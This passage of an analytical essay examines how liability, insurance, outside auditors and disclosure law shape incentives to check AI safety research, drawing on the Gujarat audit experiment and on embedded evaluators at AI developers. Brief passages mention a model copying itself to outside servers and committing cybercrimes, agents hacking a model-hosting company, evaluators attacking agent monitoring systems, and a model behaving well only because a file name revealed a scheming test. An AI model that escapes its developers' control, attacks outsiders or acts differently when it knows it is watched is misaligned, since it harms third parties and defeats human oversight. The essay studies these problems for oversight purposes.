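To make a developer pay in proportion to the risk its model added, a court has to know how large that risk was, which the developer may not have tested. Courts have sometimes divided damages by market share instead, but then a careful firm pays as much per sale as a careless one. Goldberg and Zipursky note that California's highest court accepted market-share liability for DES, a drug that harmed people exposed to it before birth. With few exceptions, other state high courts have refused to extend it to products such as asbestos, lead paint and tobacco.

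### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability to customers often isn't worth what it costs. Companies already have reason to make safe products, because dangerous ones lose sales and break safety regulations, so only any additional safety from liability should count in its favor. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found no measurable safety gain from liability. Legal expenses average more than a dollar for each dollar that victims receive.

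In the software example, this argument depends on whether the company would have checked without liability. Suppose a $2 million case also costs $2 million in legal expenses. If the company checks, there is a 1% chance that a traced defect leads to a case, so legal expenses average $20,000. If the company would otherwise have skipped the check, liability gains society $110,000 before those expenses and is well worth having. If fear of losing customers would have made the company check anyway, the $20,000 buys no extra safety.

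Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the evidence is far too weak to justify abolishing a body of law. They describe it as anecdotes about falling sales, a few inconclusive studies and some economic theory, and doubt that any area of law could survive if judged this way. They also object that Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators without explaining why, and ignore the principle that people wrongly injured by a product should be able to hold its maker to account.

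The case against liability is weakest for hidden defects, as Shavell's own example of dirty restaurant kitchens shows. Polinsky and Shavell themselves think liability is more likely to be worthwhile for products that aren't widely sold, because their defects attract less attention, and when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill.

So their argument applies to an AI model that gives customers visibly bad answers. It applies much less to a skipped safety test that customers never hear about, and least of all when the model helps someone attack a water company and households lose their water.

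### What insurance does to the check

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to check. Suppose victims still trace half of the defects, and an insurer covers the company's full $2 million liability for a premium equal to its expected payout. The premium is then $20,000 if the company does the $50,000 check and $100,000 if it doesn't.

| | What the check is worth to the company |
|---|---|
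| No insurance, able to pay $2 million | $80,000 |
| No insurance, able to pay only $1 million | $40,000 |
| Full insurance, insurer can see the check | $80,000 |
| Full insurance, insurer can't see the check | $0 |

An insurer that can see whether the company checks offers an $80,000 discount for checking, so the company checks. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way and the company skips the check. The insurer expects this and charges $100,000.

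When insurers can't see how careful a policyholder is, they usually cover only part of each claim. Under such a policy, the company would have to pay at least $1.25 million of each claim for the check to be worth its $50,000 cost (8% × 50% × $1.25 million = $50,000). A company with only $1 million can't pay that much, so partial cover won't lead it to check.

Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance. If it goes uninsured and runs only the automated tests, its costs average $45,000. If it buys full insurance and runs the $50,000 check, they are $70,000. Much of the premium would pay for damages that the company could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. A legal duty to insure can fix this, but only if the insurer can see whether the company runs the check. Otherwise the duty lowers the value of checking to the company from $40,000 to nothing.

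Some insurers do check their clients' precautions. Trout describes American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the findings. Cyber insurers may refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Trout also cites research on environmental risks which found that firms unable to pay for the damage they cause take less care, and that compulsory insurance can reduce this problem.

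Insurance can also fail to improve safety, because a liability insurer saves money when its customer avoids a lawsuit, whether or not anyone is safer. Trout cites a finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information after attacks. An AI developer's insurer might similarly prefer that staff not write down doubts about a safety study, although a later researcher would need those doubts to find any mistake in it.

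### Would insurance make AI developers more careful?

Trout proposes a two-step test of whether insurance reduces harm. The first step is to look for problems an insurer could correct that lead companies to take too little care, such as being judgment-proof or competing in a race. The second is to ask whether insurers would correct these problems or the cover would just make companies careless. Trout generally sees the most potential in insurance against rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already put some pressure on companies to prevent smaller failures that affect the customers' own work.

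Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could benefit from the compulsory insurance the paper recommends. The paper states that the company did not fund the research.

The paper's main finding about leading AI developers contradicts Trout's earlier work, which treated inability to pay as the main problem. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid that much themselves. Many start-ups probably couldn't have, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to by raising more money. Both have grown much larger since, which strengthens the paper's conclusion about them.

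But the $20 billion figure measures how much insurers can pay, not how much harm AI could do. A developer that can pay $20 billion is still judgment-proof against a $1 trillion disaster. The finding therefore suggests a limit on what insurance can do for the richest developers, but it doesn't show that they could pay for any harm they cause.

Trout thinks other problems matter more: the race for market share, safety research that benefits competitors, the industry's shared reputation, and overconfident founders. An insurer could help by charging now for a disaster that might happen years later and by paying for research that no single developer would fund.

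The paper compares two kinds of compulsory insurance:

- A broad, shallow requirement would make many companies carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI accidents. Trout expects it to achieve little. Insurers would compete on price and wait for claims to show them the risks, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries.
- A narrow, deep requirement would make a few leading developers carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not let them use their own subsidiaries. Trout hopes they would respond by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could inspect its members and pay for shared safety research.

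Insurers might not offer the deeper cover voluntarily. Trout has talked to insurers and expects premiums of around 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for policies of a few hundred million dollars. He expects too few insurers to be willing to write policies much above $500 million. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. If developers didn't form a mutual, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

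Insurers may also be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout acknowledges that premiums might depend mostly on crude measures, such as a developer's size and the industries that use its products. Such premiums might lead developers to release fewer risky products, but they wouldn't reward a developer for rerunning a safety test. An insurer could still refuse to cover developers that skip the test, if it can find out that they did.

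Existing insurance policies do not cover most of the largest risks. Trout reports that insurance brokers generally expected these policies to cover the AI failures seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations, but that insurers were starting to exclude AI. In late 2025, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Policies also almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so they probably would not cover an attack on a water company.

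### AI liability law

Most of the law that would apply to an AI accident is much older than modern AI. In the United States, it is mainly state law on negligence and defective products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after her son's death. The judge treated the company's app as a product for claims about its design. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

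Federal law can also remove liability. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that blocked claims over the design of medical devices that had met certain federal standards. If Congress created a similar approval process for AI models, it would matter a great deal whether approval also protected developers from lawsuits.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it protects injured bystanders as well as customers. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, including evidence about checks that buyers can't see, and presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The directive compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. The European Commission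 withdrew a separate proposal on AI and negligence in 2025.

### Faulty research before it does harm

None of these liability rules penalises a developer just for relying on a bad study. Someone has to be harmed first, so the rules can improve research only if the developer expects to be sued later.

Suppose an AI system writes a faulty report concluding that a new training method is safe. The developer uses the method to train a model and releases it a year later, and the model harms someone. Under strict liability, the victim only has to connect the harm to the model. Under negligence, the victim also has to show that the developer was careless, which may mean finding the report among thousands of others in the developer's files. So the choice between the two rules matters even more for internal research than for visible defects.

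A model can also do harm before anyone sells it. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits cybercrimes. Negligence law can apply to such a case, but a rule limited to products on the market would not. The Australian investigation into OpenAI's access to the Medicare portal may show how well existing law deals with harm to people who aren't customers.

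Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most AI risk management was voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to require some practices. A 2025 California law comes closer than liability to covering internal research. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But it doesn't specify which studies they should rerun. If the state had a 10% chance of catching a violation, the maximum fine would give a developer reason to spend at most $100,000 to avoid that violation.

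An insurer can set conditions before anything goes wrong. For example, it could refuse to cover a new model until someone outside the research team has rerun the main safety studies. The insurer would need access to the studies and people who can judge them. Without these, it could not base premiums on how many studies a developer had rerun.

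## Outside auditors and who pays them

An insurer can't reward careful developers until it finds out which ones are careful, and customers and courts have the same difficulty. An outside audit could inform all of them at once. But the auditor's own care is also hidden, because a report based on three weeks of testing can look much like one based on an afternoon's reading.

### Why a good firm might volunteer

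Firms with good results have a reason to publish them voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out how much disclosure this incentive could produce. Suppose five firms sell products that would be worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 to buyers who knew their quality. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free.

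If no firm discloses its quality, buyers pay the average, $60. The two best firms can get more by proving their quality, so they do. The remaining three firms are worth $40 on average, so the $60 firm discloses too. The last two average $30, so the $40 firm also discloses. Only the worst firm stays silent, and buyers pay it $20 because they can infer its quality from its silence.

In the lemons story, owners of good cars leave the market because they can't prove their cars are good. If an outside auditor could prove a firm's quality to buyers, the firm would have a reason to pay for any check that its customers valued at more than its cost.

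The argument assumes that firms can stay silent but can't lie, so it doesn't apply to a developer's unverified announcement that it reran its safety tests.

Proof also has to be cheap enough for firms to buy it. Suppose each firm needs an audit that costs $25 per customer. The firms whose products are worth $100 and $80 still pay for one, since they keep $75 and $55. The firm with the $60 product would keep only $35, less than the $40 that buyers pay for the average unaudited product, so it skips the audit, as do the two worst firms. The worst firm now gets $40 for something worth $20. If the proof would also help competitors, disclosure costs a firm more than the auditor's fee.

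Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, described another way for firms to hide bad results, which is to pass as firms that never tested. Suppose a test shows that a product is worth either $100 or $20, with equal chances, and half of all firms never ran it. Firms with good results publish them. Buyers can't tell which of the silent firms are untested, with products worth $60 on average, and which have bad results, so they pay about $47. A firm with a bad result therefore gains about $27 by saying nothing. In AI research, a developer that never reran a safety study can truthfully say that it knows of no problem, so a developer that reran one and got a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never checked.

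Even perfect disclosure helps only if someone acts on it. If only buyers act on the findings, disclosure does little for people who aren't customers, as with the certificate in the taxi window.

### Auditing factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, so plants had good reason to want low readings.

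Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things:

- Chance decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not withhold it.
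- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from the chimney), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would put a made-up number that had to pass.

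Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported that a plant met the standard in 29% of readings. The new system cut this to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Neighbours who breathed the smoke benefited even though they bought nothing from the plants, because a regulator with power over the plants read the reports.

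The changes were all made together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment with no rechecks might have removed the auditors' reason to lie but given them no reason to take the measurements. The repeat visits were also unusually easy to interpret, because an engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the new reading with the first.

### Would more auditors help?

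Credit ratings suggest that if one auditor is lenient, competition from others will not correct it. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid for the rating.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency in a business that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. In industries where Fitch gained ground faster, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. A borrower with three agencies to choose from can more easily take its business to the most generous one.

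Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, contest this finding. They argue that Fitch did well in industries that differed in other ways, and they find no effect of competition after adjusting for this. The evidence on who pays is less disputed. Moody's started charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds while investors were still paying it. Once Standard & Poor's charged borrowers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

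So adding auditors is a doubtful remedy while the audited company picks among them. It is more promising if somebody else does the picking.

### The auditors inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. The table compares one arrangement at each company with the two systems in Gujarat.

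| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Chance | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR's funders, though Anthropic supplies free tokens | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing |
| What does the auditor see? | Emissions | Emissions | Internal data, tools and staff | Selected models, tests and records |
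| Who sees the full findings? | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI and a safety committee of its foundation's board |

Both arrangements handle payment better than the old system in Gujarat did. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for its first assessment under high access and used the free tokens mostly to analyse data. METR could afford this because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and an auditor funded by donations doesn't lose a fee when it reports bad news.

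But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argues that tokens are worth money and that a few dozen people can't watch a company of thousands, and points to METR's own disclosure of strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through an intermediary, to a foundation whose main funders invest in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

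The objection about access seems the strongest. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner. METR has some protection because throwing it out after a critical report would look terrible, but a developer could quietly let an agreement lapse. The number of staff matters less. In Gujarat, engineers rechecked only a sample of the readings, but this was enough to change what auditors reported because they didn't know which plants would be rechecked. A small team can have the same effect if it decides for itself what to check.

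Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long warned about AI. Critics of Anthropic may therefore think METR is too friendly to the company, while critics of AI regulation may think it is too alarmed. Assigning evaluators at random would partly address both complaints, if there were enough qualified evaluators to form a pool.

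### OpenAI's assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI's evaluators would also get employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's assessment pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

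Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It can ask for more access during the review. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. The public report would therefore omit the internal model's results even if that model turned out to be the worst.

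Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers can then treat the refusal as evidence, much as in the disclosure argument, even though they don't learn what the employee said.

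METR, the third assessor, will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores. The fourth, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models. Mowshowitz thinks its role closely resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. That suggests independence, but an auditor that might one day sell itself to the company it audits has more to lose from a harsh report than a nonprofit does.

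Timing affects what any of these auditors can find. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from wider demand for embedded evaluators, but its argument is sound, and it applies to internal research too. If a developer's AI systems run a flawed study in March, someone who tests a model at its release in September may never see the study.

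### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an auditor can learn at different levels of access. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers its models up to July. One part deals with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this isn't an outside opinion.

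Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact the review, though Anthropic did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

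So METR could judge whether the evidence in the report supported the conclusion, and could warn readers that the private evidence looked worse than the public evidence. It could not establish that the models were safe, or find a problem that Anthropic had missed or left out, because it was working from Anthropic's own account. Its reassurance is also short-lived, because it depends on a limit to the models' abilities that each new model may remove.

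An auditor with only a document can still catch mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report about AI systems automating research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its model, and METR found that the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the sample was too small to be very informative. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence that had appeared since. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

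Direct tests are more like the repeat visits in Gujarat. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and METR later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group. Both exercises found new weaknesses, which neither company could have hidden by writing a better report.

### More access, less to show

In November, METR published its first results from inside Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had worked there for eleven weeks from 12 August, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

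The access made a difference. Anthropic's public report had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, the level Anthropic used as an early warning. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have reached that view with much confidence.

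Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but METR had seen much less evidence for it.

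This secrecy may be justified, and it is hard to see how else a developer could show an outsider its training methods. But it moves the problem of hidden quality from the developer to the auditor, because nobody outside can repeat METR's analysis. A second evaluator with the same access could recheck a sample of it, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Rechecking also requires a claim precise enough to be shown wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Developers don't make standardised safety claims that could be clearly confirmed or refuted, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Two honest evaluators of the same model may therefore get different results, which is much less likely for two honest engineers taking readings at the same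 chimney. Auditors can usually agree on some claims about automated research, though, such as whether a rerun of a study gives the same result.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

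1. Controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The structure is sensible, and the fourth layer gives the auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose work it examined. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start".

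In Gujarat, a regulator could close a plant after a truthful reading. The accord has no such regulator. Auditors' findings go to the company's board, and the directors of a company in a race have many of the same reasons as its managers to carry on. Publishing the findings might bring pressure from customers or politicians, but the company decides which parts the auditor can publish. In Gan's model, audits alone would not slow the race either.

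The accord could also create the conditions that worried Becker and Milbourn. If six large companies each need an outside auditor and can choose their own, an evaluator known for leniency could find plenty of work. The first choices don't look lenient, because METR and Apollo have both criticised developers in public, but a company under more pressure might choose a more lenient auditor.

### Disclosure and audit law

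The California law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks addresses the weak point in the disclosure argument by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about those risks. A developer that invents a safety test therefore takes a legal risk that one staying silent does not. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, and send California summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law doesn't require outside audits. An earlier draft would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

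New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The deadline makes it harder to leave an incident undisclosed for months, but only if the developer looks for incidents.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, that explains how to comply, though Meta refused. Signatories agree to run their own tests and to bring in independent outside evaluators, whom they still choose themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find anyone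 qualified.

Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or $1.2 billion for a developer with revenue of $40 billion. With a 10% chance of getting caught, that developer could justify spending up to $120 million to avoid a violation, compared with $100,000 under the California law.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate these models itself, demand access to them, including their source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. These experts don't need the developer's goodwill to get their next job, which makes this power the closest thing in AI law to the Gujarat reform. However, it covers models on the European market and may not extend to a study that a developer's AI systems ran months before there was a model to sell.

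## When AI makes research cheap and checking stays costly

AI systems can write studies faster than any auditor can read them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu model what happens when work gets cheaper but checking it doesn't. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of AI work, but checking depends on people, who take years to train and have limited time. The researchers conclude that firms will use more and more unchecked work because doing so is profitable.

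### Two costs and the gap between them

The model gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to check = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, K is computing power, w is an expert's pay, t is how long a mistake takes to show up by itself, and S is the expert's experience. A firm uses AI for the task when AI costs less than w. It can afford to check the result when the check costs less than B, its checking budget for the task.

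The waiting time matters because an expert who approves a result is responsible for it until any error would show up. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and has an S of 5. Checking for a bug that would show up after 5 working hours costs $100. Checking for a flaw that would take a year to show up, or about 2,000 working hours, costs $40,000. With a budget of $1,000 per task, the firm checks only for the bug. The expert wouldn't spend 400 hours looking for the flaw. Most of the $40,000 pays the expert for being responsible for the result for a year.

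Here is how 100 research tasks might divide up:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | 40 | 40 |
| A person is cheaper than AI | 10 | 10 |

The verifiable share is the 40% of tasks that AI does cheaply and people can afford to check. The researchers also define a measurability gap, the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. In this example, the gap is 80% − 50% = 30%. The gap understates the problem, because 40% of tasks are done by AI and checked by nobody. If computing became so cheap that AI did all 100 tasks, the gap and the unchecked share would both be 50%.

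The cost of checking may even rise. In the model, experts gain experience by doing routine work, so if AI takes over half of that work and nobody practises in other ways, their experience (S) eventually halves and checking costs twice as much. Hiring more experienced people doesn't necessarily help, because an expert with twice the experience and three times the pay costs 50% more per check. Experts' corrections also become training data, which lets AI take over more tasks.

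### When unchecked work pays

Suppose a person can do a task without mistakes for $100, and an AI system can do it for $2. One AI result in 20 is wrong and does $5,000 of damage, of which the firm bears $1,000. A check costs $60 and catches every mistake. The table shows the average gain compared with paying the person.

| | Gain to the firm | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| AI result, unchecked | $48 | −$152 |
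| AI result, checked | $38 | $38 |

The firm uses the result unchecked because a check would cost $60 and save it only $50 in damage. A firm profits from unchecked AI work when the AI saves it more money than it expects to lose from mistakes and a check would cost more than that expected loss. If the check cost $100, society would be better off having a person do the task, but the firm would still use the AI.

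The researchers also derive how much checking a firm will choose overall. It keeps adding effort until

κ′(v) = ϑ × (1 − τ) × L × s′(v)

where v is the effort put into checking, κ′(v) is the cost of a little more effort, and s′(v) is how much that effort raises the checked share. L is the amount of AI work, 1 − τ is the share of unchecked work that goes wrong, and ϑ is the fraction of the damage that the firm bears. The equation counts the damage from one bad result as 1. For society, the best choice satisfies the same equation with ϑ = 1:

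κ′(v) = (1 − τ) × L × s′(v)

Suppose a firm's AI systems produce 10,000 results a month, 5% of them are wrong, and each wrong one does $10,000 of damage. Checking one more percentage point of the results covers 100 more and catches five mistakes, which saves society $50,000. If the firm bears a fifth of the damage, it saves $10,000. Suppose also that checking the first percentage point costs $1,000 a month, the second $2,000, and so on. The firm will then check 10% of its results, although checking 50% would be best for society.

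The equation has the odd consequence that a firm with more AI work checks a larger share of it, because checking each percentage point then prevents more damage at the same cost. The assumption of a constant cost fits an automated tool that can scan any number of results. If people have to read each result, checking a percentage point costs ten times as much when output grows tenfold. The researchers expect that firms with too few experts will check only samples.

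In the model, unchecked work also has no value even when it is right. This is too pessimistic, because a correct result is useful whether or not anyone has confirmed it. The prediction that firms check too little doesn't depend on this assumption, but the warnings about the whole economy do.

### Checks that don't need many people

The model's main assumption, that checking stays tied to human time, describes mathematics poorly. A program can check a formal proof of 100,000 lines without anyone reading them. The researchers themselves treat new proofs as easy to verify, and they count any check that a machine can run as ordinary AI work, so its cost falls with the price of computing. A person still has to confirm what the formal statement means, but this takes no longer when the proof is ten times as long.

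Rerunning experiments also takes more computing than human time, so the model probably overstates the future cost of these checks too. But neither a proof nor a rerun can establish that the researcher asked the right question. A program might prove that a piece of code never deletes a file without permission, but it can't prove that a new training method makes an AI model honest, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty that covers everything the model might tell its users.

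*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. They may disagree about a fuzzy one, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. The assumption that checking needs people is most plausible for fuzzy tasks, unless AI systems can judge those as well.

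### AI reviewers and shared errors

AI reviewers get cheaper along with the AI systems that do the research, so they could close the gap. But if a reviewer has the same blind spots as the system it reviews, the firm will count wrong results as checked. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this a false confidence trap. In their model, a correlation penalty multiplies the harm done by the remaining gap. With a penalty of 4, AI reviewers would have to close more than three quarters of the gap to leave things better than before. The researchers assume the penalty is large but don't estimate it.

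A reviewer can be accurate overall and still miss many errors. Suppose an AI system writes 100 reports, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer that approves all 90 correct reports and 5 of the wrong ones is right 95% of the time, but it lets through half of the wrong reports. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a reviewer accepts the actual errors of the system it checks, since overall accuracy can hide this.

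Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

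The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models were mostly older ones, and people often disagreed about the questions too, so the figure of 2.2 may not apply to reviews of research. But the results show that models from different companies can share many of their errors.

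Better models may not solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). AI models have changed a lot since then, so the trend needs to be tested on newer ones.

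There is some evidence that adding a review by a different model catches more errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code and writing by one model, containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the outside model's ability may explain the gain. A weaker outside model was no better than the original one. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors, which may be easier for a model to detect than its own mistakes.

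*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on scientific manuscripts from one venue. It concludes that current models can write useful comments for a human reviewer, but shouldn't score papers, screen them or check their figures. Its results also suggest that a mixture of models may do better than either alone.

Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. An AI system may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, when writing a test for scheming, it might put the word "scheming" in the name of a file that the tested model can see. The model might then behave well only because the file name revealed the test.

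### Who pays along a supply chain

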